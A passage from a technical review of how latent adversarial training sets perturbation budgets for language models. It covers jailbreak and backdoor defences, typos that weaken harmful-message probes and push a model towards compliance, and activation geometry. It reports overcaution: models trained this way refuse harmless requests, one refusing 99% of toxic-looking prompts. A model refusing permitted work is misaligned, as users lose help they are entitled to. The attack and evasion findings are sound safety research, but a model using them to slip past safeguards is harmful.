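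As a second limit, they clipped the perturbed activations during each attack to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, the group of examples the model processes together. If the unperturbed values in a batch run from −4 to 9 and an attack pushes a value to 11, clipping reduces it to 9. They did this to reduce the risk of moving activations into an irrelevant part of the latent space.

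This limit is loose. The description suggests a single range for all neurons, in which case a neuron that normally stays between −0.1 and 0.1 could still reach 9. Even if each neuron had its own range, their values might form a combination that no text produces, just as a person's height and weight can each be ordinary but very unusual together.

Neurons' activations have different ranges, a problem image researchers did not have because all pixel values share one scale. Casper and colleagues tried a normalised limit, which multiplies each entry of δ by the standard deviation of that neuron's activations in the batch. A neuron whose activations vary 20 times as much as another's can then move 20 times as far. Normalising made no clear difference to their results in image classification, text classification or text generation.

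Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four roughly evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer, because this usually worked better than perturbing one. They used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks, and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on harmful behaviour. The attacker could change activations only at the positions of the prompt.

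They chose the limit for each experiment through a hyperparameter sweep, which means training with several settings and keeping one. They do not report the values they tried or the ones they kept. They also do not specify their rule for choosing, although their stated goal was to remove unwanted behaviour with little loss in ordinary use.

In one experiment, a model was trained to forget hazardous knowledge by scrambling its activations at a chosen layer. An attack two layers earlier needed a smaller budget ε, because a larger one made the attacker strong enough to stop the model from forgetting.

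### A share of the average embedding

CAT, by Xhonneux and colleagues, has the clearest rule. It perturbs each token embedding in the prompt separately and limits the size of each perturbation to ε, expressed as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. An ε of 0.05 therefore lets each embedding change by up to about a twentieth of that average.

The values are less clear, because the main text and appendix differ. The main text gives 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama 2, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for two smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3-mini. The appendix lists 0.3 for both smaller models under CAT. For CAPO, a variant of CAT that needs no ordinary training data, it lists 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini therefore has three different budgets in one paper, the largest six times the smallest.

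Xhonneux and colleagues also trained seven Gemma models with values of ε between 0.00125 and 0.3, while varying a second setting that controls how strongly training separates safe answers from harmful ones. The results ranged from robust models with no remaining usefulness to models slightly less robust than the original. According to the main text, a larger ε gave more robustness and less usefulness. But in the appendix, as ε rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, robustness fell to almost nothing and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 0 to about 0.39. The main text fits what adversarial training usually does, so the appendix probably has the direction reversed.

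### The value 6

Both 2026 methods use a limit of 6. Assogba and colleagues justify it only by saying that they follow the procedure of the original LAT papers, but the number does not appear in those papers. It may come from the code that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Assogba and colleagues apply the same limit at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24 of four different models.

The personality-trait paper fixed ε at 6 on Qwen3-8B, then used it unchanged on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. It justifies this choice with an experiment that varied ε. Attack success fell steadily as ε grew, but with clearly diminishing returns beyond 1. The paper argues that 6 lies well inside the flat part of the curve, so the exact value matters little and can be reused on other models. However, the curve covers only attack success, so it implies that a larger ε brings little extra benefit but doesn't show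 whether it also brings little extra harm. A curve measured on one model also cannot show where the flat part begins on another.

A limit has no effect unless the attacker can reach it. Assogba and colleagues let the attacker take 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. Suppose that each step changes every number in δ by at most 0.001, as it would with the signed steps that Xhonneux and colleagues use. Starting from zero, 16 steps could then change each number by at most 0.016. For an activation with 4,096 numbers, the greatest possible length of δ would be

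$$0.016 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.016 \times 64 \approx 1.02$$

In that case the limit of 6 would have no effect, and the size and number of the steps would determine the real budget. Ordinary gradient steps have no such cap, and Assogba and colleagues do not specify which kind they used. The attacker in the personality-trait paper also takes 16 steps. If similarly small steps limited how far it could move, that would help explain why raising ε above 1 made so little difference.

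### One limit per token or one per prompt

Only Xhonneux and colleagues state clearly that their limit applies to each token. The formulas in both 2024 LAT papers use a single δ for each training example. Taken literally, that means one limit for the whole prompt, but code that limited each token separately would also fit the descriptions.

The difference can be large. If a prompt has $n$ tokens and each token's perturbation has a length of at most ε, the length of all of them together is

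$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2 + \dots + \|\delta_n\|^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

If ε = 6 applies to each token, the total change can reach 30 for a prompt of 25 tokens, 60 for 100 tokens and 120 for 400 tokens. If it applies to the whole prompt, an attacker with 100 tokens can change each of them by 0.6, or change one token by 6 and leave the rest alone. Two developers could therefore both report "ε = 6" for a 100-token prompt while one allowed a total change ten times as large as the other.

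A per-token limit can allow the same perturbation relative to the prompt's size at any prompt length. If every activation has length $r$, the activations of an $n$-token prompt have total length $r\sqrt{n}$, and a per-token limit of $ε$ allows a total perturbation of $ε\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio stays at $ε/r$. Under a whole-prompt limit, the ratio shrinks as the prompt gets longer. But under a per-token limit, a longer prompt gives the attacker more vectors to change, and attention can carry the effects of all of them into the answer.

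Attacking several layers further increases the total, because the residual stream carries earlier additions forward. The personality-trait paper uses five attack points. With a limit of 6 at each, additions that all point in the same direction at one token position can sum to a length of 30 by layer 30. This sum excludes how the layers in between respond to the additions.

### The same number in different models

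A fixed ε can also be a strong attack on one model and a weak one on another. In most current transformers, each attention or feed-forward block first normalises the vector it reads, which removes information about the vector's overall length. If $N$ is this normalisation and $c$ is any positive number, then, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$N(c\,h) = N(h)$$

Suppose someone multiplies by 10 every vector that such a model's embeddings and layers add to the residual stream. Each block still reads the same normalised vectors, so the model gives the same answers to every prompt. But an activation of length 20 now has length 200, so a perturbation of length 6 falls from 30% of the activation's length to 3%. Allowing the same attack now requires a limit of 60 instead of 6.

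Assogba and colleagues applied one LAT recipe to four models and got very different results. They measured usefulness as the average of three 0-to-100 scores, for knowledge, following instructions and fluency. After LAT with a limit of 6, this average fell by 1.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 8.7 for Gemma-2-2b, 23.7 for Gemma-2-9b and 48.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also had the smallest gain in safety, as one would expect if 6 were a relatively small budget for it. But the models differ in more than scale, and they may have reacted differently to the shared training data or learning rate. Layer numbers also correspond to different relative depths, since layer 24 is near the end of Gemma-2-2b's 26 layers but only a little past the middle of Gemma-2-9b's 42.

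The same problem arises between layers of one model. If a token's embedding had length 1 and its activation at layer 24 had length 60, a limit of 6 would allow a change six times as long as the embedding but only a tenth as long as the later activation. To deal with this, Casper and colleagues set ε to a fixed share of the activations' length in each batch when they compared layers.

The LAT papers' limit of 6 is not directly comparable to CAT's 0.05, which is multiplied by the average embedding length. The two limits are equal only if that length is 120.

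### Four kinds of justification

Most of the papers, including all three from 2024, justify their budgets by some form of trade-off between robustness and usefulness. The flat curve in the personality-trait paper is a one-sided version of the same argument. The best trade-off also depends on the rest of the training setup. Sheshadri and colleagues protect usefulness by also training on unperturbed ordinary conversations, or by penalising changes in the model's predictions on them. CAT uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. Personality-trait training uses no such data, and its developers stopped after 30 steps because the model then began to lose usefulness. An ε that suits one setup may therefore be too large for another.

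CAT's budgets and the layer comparison by Casper and colleagues both rely on scaling ε to the typical size of embeddings or activations. Scaling makes values easier to compare, but it doesn't determine how large ε should be. For example, it gives no reason to choose 5% of an embedding's length over 30%, and Xhonneux and colleagues used both.

Some of the rules, including clipping, are meant to keep perturbed activations near ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also give this reason in an appendix, where they call the usual ball "arguably unnatural" because activations vary more along some directions than others. They tested a ball stretched to follow that variation. But staying near ordinary activations is a weaker condition than preserving meaning. If an attack replaced the activations of the question about killing a person with those of the Python question, the new activations would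 be ordinary, but the request would have changed.

Preserving meaning appears as a reason only in that same appendix, in an experiment on making a model forget Harry Potter. Sheshadri and colleagues worked out the directions of variation from passages about Harry Potter and generic rewrites of them. They hoped the attack would then act on features that preserve a passage's meaning but stop the model from recognising its connection to the books. They did not test whether the perturbed activations kept the meaning. The model forgot less than with the ordinary ball but kept more of its general ability. They also changed which weights they trained, so the shape of the ball may not be the cause of these differences. They did not use this method for the jailbreak experiments. None of the five papers sets ε by measuring meaning.

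### The defenders' reply

Defenders of these methods can argue that the latent attacker of Casper and colleagues is a training device and does not stand for a real attacker. On this view, ε is a setting like the learning rate and does not need to preserve meaning, as long as the trained model resists text attacks it has not seen and still helps with ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an embedding attack without any limit still broke all their trained models. That would be a serious failure if ε described a real attacker's limits, but it matters much less if ε is only a training setting.

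Casper and colleagues suggest that future work could go further and train a model never to produce certain harmful strings, even against a latent attacker with very few restrictions. The ball could be very large for that goal, because those strings would be wrong whatever the activations represented. But targeted LAT also trains the model to refuse, which is correct only if the perturbed activations still represent a harmful request.

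A sweep can select a budget only for what developers measure. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as their harmful training data, including "Tell me how to kill a linux process". Phi-3-mini answered 39 of them before CAT and 26 afterwards. Its MMLU score fell only from 69.4 to 67.3, partly because they ran that test without the chat formatting in which the model refuses. A developer who chose ε by MMLU would therefore have missed the refusals. The size of the budget alone does not explain them, since Gemma answered all 40 requests and the appendix lists the same ε of 0.3 for it.

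The personality-trait paper reports a more extreme case, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with ordinary targeted LAT. Its developers picked the most robust checkpoint whose scores on standard tests had not fallen significantly. That checkpoint refused 99% of a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, up from 53% before training.

The reply also applies only to models on which someone has run the tests. If a developer uses ε = 6 on a new model, those tests don't show that it will work there. The 48-point loss on Llama-3.1-8B shows how much a recipe can harm a model it wasn't tuned for.

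## Does a larger perturbation mean a larger change in meaning?

A longer perturbation usually has a larger effect if the direction, the token position and the starting activation all stay the same. If any of them changes, length is a poor guide to the effect, and a latent attacker can choose the direction freely. A single typo can move an activation by most of the activation's own length without changing the request, while a smaller shift towards a particular concept can change what the model writes about.

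Most of the evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies what a model's internal vectors represent, and few of these studies measured meaning. Some compare the activations in a late layer with and without the perturbation. Others compare next-token predictions, usually by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. Both measures can change when meaning doesn't. For example, a perturbation that makes a model more likely to begin its reply with "Certainly" than with "Sure" changes the predictions, but the model may still be answering the same request.

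A small difference in activations can also accompany a large difference in meaning. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out that training shapes a model's final activations to predict the next token rather than to summarise the text. In one of its example sentences, a CEO says that a deal was "done", and in another, a surgeon says the same of a procedure. Just before "done", both sentences could continue with much the same words, so their final activations may be close together even though the sentences are about different things.

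### Typos that move activations a long way

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how ordinary typing errors change activations. They replaced letters in 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words with their neighbours on the keyboard. They compared the activation at the misspelled token with the activation at the same position in the clean prompt, at four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so each comparison was between one token and its replacement.

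On average, the typo turned the activation by 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer, and barely changed its length. To compare these angles with a perturbation budget, we need to convert them to distances. If two vectors both have length $R$ and the angle between them is θ, the distance between them is

$$\|x' - x\| = 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

This gives 0.73$R$ for 43° and 0.94$R$ for 56°, so one wrong letter moved the activation by 73% to 94% of its length. An activation of length 20 would move by about 15 to 19, far outside a ball of radius 6. The budgets in continuous adversarial training are only 5% to 30% of the average embedding length, but they apply to the embeddings, while this study measured later layers.

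The activation was bound to move somewhat, because it still carries information about which token is at that position, and the token had changed. It would be useful to compare this with the angle produced by swapping in a real word that changes the request. The study doesn't report that angle, so we can't tell whether 43° to 56° is large for a change of token.

About ten tokens after the typo, the change in angle had fallen below 15% of its original size. A typo would therefore be a much larger change relative to a limit on each token than to a limit on the whole prompt. In a 100-token prompt whose activations all have length $R$, a change of 0.8$R$ at one token is 80% of the length of that token's activation but only 8% of the length of all the activations joined into one vector, ignoring the smaller changes at later tokens.

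David and colleagues also report that activations from different prompts were 34.6° apart. They measured this angle at the end of the message but the 43° to 56° at the typo itself, so the figures don't show that a typo moves an activation further than a change of topic does. The table shows the fair comparisons. All rows except the first are from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the last column applies the formula above.

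| Change | Position of the activation | Angle | Distance as a share of activation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | At the typo | 43° to 56° | 0.73 to 0.94 |
| Wrong letter, ten tokens before the end | End of message | 4.7° | 0.08 |
| Missing space, ten tokens before the end | End of message | 3.4° | 0.06 |
| Final question mark becomes a full stop | End of message | 7.9° | 0.14 |
| Final question mark becomes a slash | End of message | 26.4° | 0.46 |
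| A different prompt | End of message | 34.6° | 0.59 |

By this measure, a typo in the middle of a message is a small change, as it should be. The slash hardly alters the question, yet it turns the activation three quarters as far as a different prompt does, which makes it harder to infer a change in meaning from distance.

Short prompts can shift even more, because a typo in them is never far from the end. When a typo changed "France" to "Crance" in "What is the capital of France?", the activation at the end of the message turned by 44.2°. Llama replied that the user probably meant France, and that its capital is Paris.

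To check whether meaning survived, David and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare 594 pairs of responses to clean and misspelled prompts. The misspelled prompts had more errors than the single typos above, with either about three small errors near the end or a typo in every second word. Claude judged that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of pairs, but that the two responses were substantively the same in only 76.6%. The heavier typos caused most of the differences. Across models and types of prompt, the share of equivalent responses ranged from 82% to 96% with about three errors and from 50% to 76% with a typo in every second word.

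Some of the changed responses were safety failures. In 27 of 294 pairs with harmful prompts, the typos reversed the model's decision to refuse or comply, and 15 of those reversals were towards compliance. Llama refused to help someone who wanted to break into the Pentagon. When every second word of the same message had a typo, it declined but also described the building's barriers and access control. The activation at the end of the message had turned by 45.8°, almost the same angle as for the question about France. The typos didn't change what either message asked for, and the size of the shift didn't indicate that the answer about France would stay correct while the answer about the Pentagon would get worse.

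A large shift can also affect software that reads the activations. David and colleagues trained a probe (a simple classifier) to detect harmful messages from the activation at the end of the message. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of harmful ones. The bundle of small errors reduced this to 85.4%. They recovered almost all of the loss by adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message and training the probe on the activation at the end of that passage, where the typos had less effect.

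### Paraphrases and edits

The distance between activations carries some information about meaning. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) compares paraphrases of a query with unrelated queries that share more of its words. The unrelated queries had an average word similarity of 0.61 to the original, compared with 0.51 for the paraphrases, but the paraphrases' activations were closer to the original's in Euclidean distance.

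How well the distance between activations tracks a difference in meaning depends on the layer. According to *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), paraphrases have dissimilar activations in early layers, where their different wording dominates, and similar ones in the central layers. Random pairs of sentences have a similarity of about zero in every layer. A ball around an activation, if it can correspond to a meaning at all, is more likely to do so in the central layers than in the embeddings, where continuous adversarial training puts it.

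However, these comparisons only involve texts that somebody wrote. They show that paraphrases of a query tend to be closer to it than unrelated queries are, but not that everything within some distance of the query means the same thing. A latent attack usually produces activations that lie between or beyond those of ordinary texts.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) found a less consistent relationship in how models represent multiple-choice questions. For each layer, Eliasof measured how strongly the activations at every pair of token positions vary together, then used a ratio to compare the links between different answer options with the links inside each option. Edits that changed a question's meaning altered this ratio in late layers more than a superficial edit did. But rewrites that kept the meaning also altered it strongly, sometimes more than the meaning-changing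 edits did. The ratio summarises how tokens relate to one another, so this result does not directly compare distances between activations. Eliasof also cautions that the edits changed wording and content together.

A more controlled test in the same paper suggests the opposite. One question reads "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?" Changing "left of" to "right of" reverses the answer, while renaming the two people Clara and David does not change the relation. With the number of tokens held fixed, reversing the relation changed the late layers more than renaming did, on 30 sets of questions for one model and 20 for another. However, the measure treats the tokens of the correct answer differently from those of the wrong one, and the reversal swaps which answer is correct, so part of the larger change may come from relabelling the tokens.

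### Activation plateaus

Small perturbations often have almost no effect. In *Interim research report* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel fed ten-token snippets of web text to the 2019 model GPT-2 small and rotated the last token's activation in random directions at an early layer. The KL divergence of the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, a distance of 68% of the activation's length. They call this flat region an activation plateau, and they found none when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

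Even vectors that closely imitate real activations are less robust to noise. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had extracted from the model. They matched how often each direction normally appears and the angles between directions. But the plateaus around these activations, where small perturbations have little effect, were still less flat than those around real ones. The model's tolerance for noise seems to depend on starting from a state it normally produces.

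*Activation plateaus* (2025) traces the effect to particular parts of GPT-2 Large. The experiment uses two texts that differ only in the last token, and gradually changes that token's activation from one version to the other. For some pairs, activations in later layers stay close to those of the first text for much of the way, then change abruptly and stay close to those of the second. For other pairs, they change steadily, without plateaus. Each layer makes the plateaus a little flatter and the jump between them sharper. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward blocks constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference.

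Perturbations early in the model pass through more layers that can dampen them. This is another reason, besides differences in activation length, that the same ε is not equivalent at layer 8 and layer 30.

Why plateaus exist is less clear. One theory is that models represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another, and plateaus would be a side effect of how the model suppresses the resulting noise. But a model could also learn to tolerate noise for other reasons, and a reader of the 2024 report commented that its results can be explained without this theory. A perturbation budget depends on the tolerance existing and having a limit, whatever the cause.

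Plateaus are also the best evidence that a perturbation's size predicts its effect. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) lengthened perturbations in the middle of GPT-2 small from 0 to 101 and averaged the results over two million tokens. For comparison, two real activations there are about 82 apart on average. Along a given kind of direction, KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. Someone who knew the direction and where the plateau ended could choose an ε that left the predictions almost unchanged.

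### Do plateaus correspond to meanings?

If each plateau contained one meaning, a developer could keep perturbations inside it and know that the request still meant the same thing. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this idea. It calls an area where the model's output hardly changes a "stable region". Its experiment also moves the last token's activation in a straight line between two prompts, starting after the first layer.

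One of Janiak and colleagues' prompt pairs is "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". The output stayed near that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed near that of the second. For another pair, which describes a cloud of mist and a cloud of dust, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They conclude that dissimilar prompts tend to occupy different stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one. The regions do not exist in untrained models, and their borders become sharper as models grow or train for longer.

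But "similar" in these examples mostly means that similar words could come next. One of the dissimilar pairs is "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and the same sentence ending in "him". Most people would consider those close in meaning. The model treats them differently because "her" is likely to be followed by "mom", while "him" is likely to end the sentence.

The larger test in the paper has the same limitation. Janiak and colleagues took random passages from old books and sorted pairs by how sharply the output jumped. Pairs with the gentlest change contained otherwise unrelated passages that ended in the same token, while pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. This is to be expected, because the experiment replaces a single token's activation after one layer, when that activation probably still reflects little beyond the token itself.

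The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because better models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts. Gemma did not show the pattern of the other model families.

All of these plateau experiments used fragments of ordinary text, such as web pages and novels, rather than requests to a chat model. We therefore don't know whether a border separates "How do I kill a person?" from "How do I kill a Python process?", or how far a perturbation would have to go to cross it.

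### Equal sizes, unequal effects

The distance to the edge of a plateau depends on the direction, though early measurements exaggerated one of the differences between directions. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed activations towards either another real activation or a random point with the same overall statistics. The output changed most steeply at an average perturbation length of about 21 for real targets and 26 for random ones, compared with a typical activation length of 56. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported a similar gap.

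Lee and Heimersheim then found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from an activation $A$ towards a target $B$ means adding a multiple of $B - A$, which removes part of $A$, so some of the effect came from erasing the original activation. When they used differences between two other activations instead, real and random targets gave nearly the same results. The 2024 report now carries a note expressing less confidence in its findings about direction. However, perturbations along directions in which activations normally vary still had more effect than equally long perturbations in completely random directions.

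Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoided the flaw by turning each activation without changing its length:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\hat{d}$$

Here $a$ is the original activation, $\alpha$ is the angle of rotation, and $\hat{d}$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $a$. Equal angles then give equal distances. They applied these rotations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activations moved in the second-to-last layer.

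Some of their directions represented concepts. To get a direction for gender, for instance, they subtracted the average activation of sentences like "She ran home" from that of sentences like "He ran home". They made 33 of these directions, for concepts such as wealth and sentiment and for natural and programming languages.

The edge of the plateau was first defined by the same amount of change for every direction, but the most responsive direction had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive one, measured by KL divergence. The most responsive directions therefore crossed the common threshold after a tiny turn, while the least responsive never reached it. The common threshold was replaced with a separate one for each pair of directions.

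They then asked whether the model reacts to a perturbation's overall size or to the particular concepts it contains. To find out, they compared turns towards single concepts with turns towards mixtures of two. If α₁ and α₂ are the angles at which each concept alone reaches the edge of the plateau, they model the angle α for a mixture as

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

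where φ sets the proportions of the mixture and $p$ is the exponent they fit to the data. If $p$ is 2, then after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each direction, splitting a push between the two makes no difference. If $p$ is greater than 2, the model is more sensitive to a single concept than to a mixture, so the mixture has to go further to reach the edge.

The median exponent was 2.30 across 318 pairs of concept directions and 2.02 for random directions. The exponent for concepts stayed above 2 in five other models, at other layers, and with KL divergence as the measure instead of distance.

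The difference is consistent but modest. If the model is equally sensitive to two concepts and we mix them equally, the equation implies that the mixture needs a push $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as either concept alone, measured by sin α. This factor is 1 when $p = 2$ and about 1.05 when $p = 2.3$, so the mixture needs a push only about 5% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that the true exponent is higher because their directions only approximate the concepts the model uses. In a small artificial network whose concepts they knew exactly, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4, which would make the push 12% to 15% larger.

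For a latent attack, the 70-fold range matters more than the exponent, which by design excludes differences in sensitivity between single directions. An ε-ball allows the same distance in every direction. If ε is small enough to keep perturbations in the most sensitive directions on the plateau, it may be far too small to have any effect in the others. Projected gradient descent searches for damaging directions, so the plateau's tolerance of random 40° turns is little evidence of how far an attacker would need to go.

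In an example from the same paper, the unmodified model continued "The other day I met someone who" by describing a person who wanted to move to Austin. After a turn of 30° towards poverty, the person could not afford food, and after a turn of 20° towards the female direction, the person was a woman wearing earrings. These turns moved the activation by 52% and 35% of its length, less than the typos did at the misspelled token, though the models and layers differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. The perturbations changed the content of the output, but both continuations are acceptable because the opening leaves the person's circumstances open.

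### Different vectors with similar effects

Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that one cannot tell from the resulting behaviour which vector was added, because many different vectors have the same effect.

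Their argument starts from a linear approximation. If $J$ is the matrix that converts a small change in an activation into a change in the output scores, then adding a steering vector $v$ changes the scores by approximately $Jv$. Any vector $v_0$ for which $Jv_0 = 0$ has no effect on the scores, so $v + v_0$ steers the model in the same way as $v$:

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Since $v_0$ can be as long as we like while the approximation holds, two perturbations of very different sizes could produce the same output.

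The number of such directions in a real model is uncertain. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that they make up about 94% of the space in Llama-3.1-8B and 86% to 88% in Qwen2.5-3B. But they inferred this from how activations vary across 200 prompts, without calculating $J$. With one activation per prompt, the method could find at most 199 directions of variation, out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama. Even if it had found all 199, it would have classed at least 95% of the space as inactive for any model of that width, so the high percentage is weak evidence.

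They also tested the claim on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered both models towards each trait, then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector and scored the text again with automatic classifiers. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible difference. Across three sets of prompts, the differences stayed moderate on new topics and genres, but some for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the original kind of prompt. They attribute these larger differences to noisy classifiers.

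The test may have been easy to pass, because the added vectors reportedly had length 1, which would be small if the steering vectors were much longer. In another comparison, two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in substantially opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but the resulting texts had similar sentiment scores. This could mean that very different vectors steer equally well, or that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

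Outputs with similar trait scores can still differ in meaning. Polite replies about two different topics, for example, can get the same score. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how the raw scores for the next token changed when they added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. These scores moved 54% to 105% as much as they had under the original steering. The traits stayed about the same in the main test, but a vector of this size clearly affected the output.

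They regard the effect as small because replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the scores further. For Qwen, however, distance alone can explain this. Replacing a vector of length $r$ with a perpendicular one of the same length moves it a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$, while adding the perpendicular vector moves it a distance of $r$. If the scores moved in proportion to distance, the ratio of the effect of adding to the effect of replacing would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The measured ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen. They were between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama, so direction seems to have made some difference there too.

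## Is Euclidean distance the right measure, and what could replace it?

Euclidean distance is a workable measure of perturbation size within one layer of one trained model, but it does not carry over reliably to other layers or models. The same distance limit ε can allow a strong attack on one model and a weak attack on another, even if the two models answer every prompt identically. Several replacements avoid this problem, but none alone ensures that a request keeps its meaning. The replacement closest to behaviour limits how far the model's predictions may change, which would rule out the attacks that safety researchers study.

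### Two models with the same answers

Rescaling everything a transformer writes to its residual stream leaves its answers essentially unchanged, because each layer normalises what it reads. A common normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The activation (3, 4) has a root mean square of √12.5, or about 3.54, so the next layer reads (0.85, 1.13). An attacker with ε = 1 can add (1, 0), which changes the activation to (4, 4), and the layer then reads (1, 1).

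In a copy of the model with everything multiplied by 10, the activation is (30, 40) and the layer still receives (0.85, 1.13). But adding (1, 0) now gives (31, 40), which the layer receives as (0.87, 1.12), so the same perturbation has almost no effect. A budget of 20% of the activation's length accounts for the rescaling. It allows a perturbation of length 1 in the first model and 10 in the copy, where adding (10, 0) to (30, 40) means the layer receives (1, 1) again.

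Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw a general rule from cases like this. If two sets of weights compute the same function but give some quantity different values, that quantity describes the weights and not the function. Rescaling changes lengths, distances and the sizes of interventions, but not angles. Their example is a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction in activations that governs refusal, and who both removed it from activations and added it to them. Adding the direction requires choosing a length, but removing it does not.

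Yao and colleagues also consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the distances in that model are facts about it, even if other weights would have produced the same behaviour. They accept this, but say that anyone who draws a wider conclusion should first show that the distances are stable across training runs. The objection is a fair defence of latent adversarial training on a single model, since a developer can tune ε on one network even if a rescaled equivalent could exist. It doesn't justify copying that ε to another network or layer.

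### Stretching the last layer

At the last layer there is more freedom, and a relative budget does not survive it. A model computes the score of each token by multiplying its final vector λ with that token's output vector γ. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that any invertible matrix $A$ can change both vectors without changing the score:

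$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top(A\gamma) = \lambda^\top A^{-1}A\,\gamma = \lambda^\top\gamma$$

Since training depends on these vectors only through the scores, the training objective gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another.

Suppose three prompts have the final vectors P = (1, 1), Q = (2, 1) and R = (1, 3). Q is at distance 1 from P, and R is at distance 2. If we multiply every first coordinate by 4 and halve every second one, P becomes (4, 0.5), Q becomes (8, 0.5) and R becomes (4, 1.5), so Q is now at distance 4 from P and R is at distance 1. To keep the token scores the same, we divide the first coordinates of the output matrix by 4 and double the second ones. For example, a token with the output vector (3, 1) had a score of 3 + 1 = 4 for prompt P. Its new vector is (0.75, 2), and its score is still 0.75 × 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

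Every prediction stays the same, but Q is now further from P than R is, when before it was nearer. A budget of 80% of P's length would include Q but not R in the original coordinates, and R but not Q in the new ones.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, state that this freedom extends to all the hidden layers, because the residual stream is a sum and matrix multiplication is linear. However, the stream is normalised before each layer reads it, and normalisation is not linear. If we stretch the activation (3, 4) as above, the next layer's weights can reverse the stretch, but normalisation has already divided by the length of the stretched vector, so the layer ends up with 0.41 times the vector it should have read. For the activation (4, 3), the factor is 0.31, and no fixed matrix can correct an error that differs from token to token.

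With this kind of normalisation, the only transformations of earlier layers' activations that can leave the model's behaviour exactly unchanged are therefore rotations and uniform rescaling. Both preserve relative distances and angles. There is an exception inside attention, where scores come from multiplying a query vector by a key vector. Yao and colleagues show that stretching one and shrinking the other leaves attention unchanged, and that the usual method of encoding token positions limits this freedom without removing it. An attack on the keys would face the same problem as an attack on the last layer, but attacks on the residual stream avoid it.

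Training may also favour some coordinates over others that are mathematically just as valid. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* notes that Euclidean geometry sometimes encodes meaning reasonably well, and argues that gradient descent tends to make the representations of independent concepts almost perpendicular. Versions of a model with badly stretched coordinates may be mathematically possible but rarely produced by training.

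### Geometries built from concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch propose to choose the geometry by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Lengths and angles follow from an inner product, a rule that multiplies two vectors to give a number. In their causal inner product, the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, give the explicit form for two output vectors:

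$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle = \gamma^\top \Sigma^{-1}\gamma'$$

Here Σ is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Stretching the output vectors by $A$ turns Σ into $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the two changes cancel.

A latent attacker perturbs activations, not output vectors. The matching length for a perturbation δ of the final activation is

$$\|\delta\|_C = \sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta}$$

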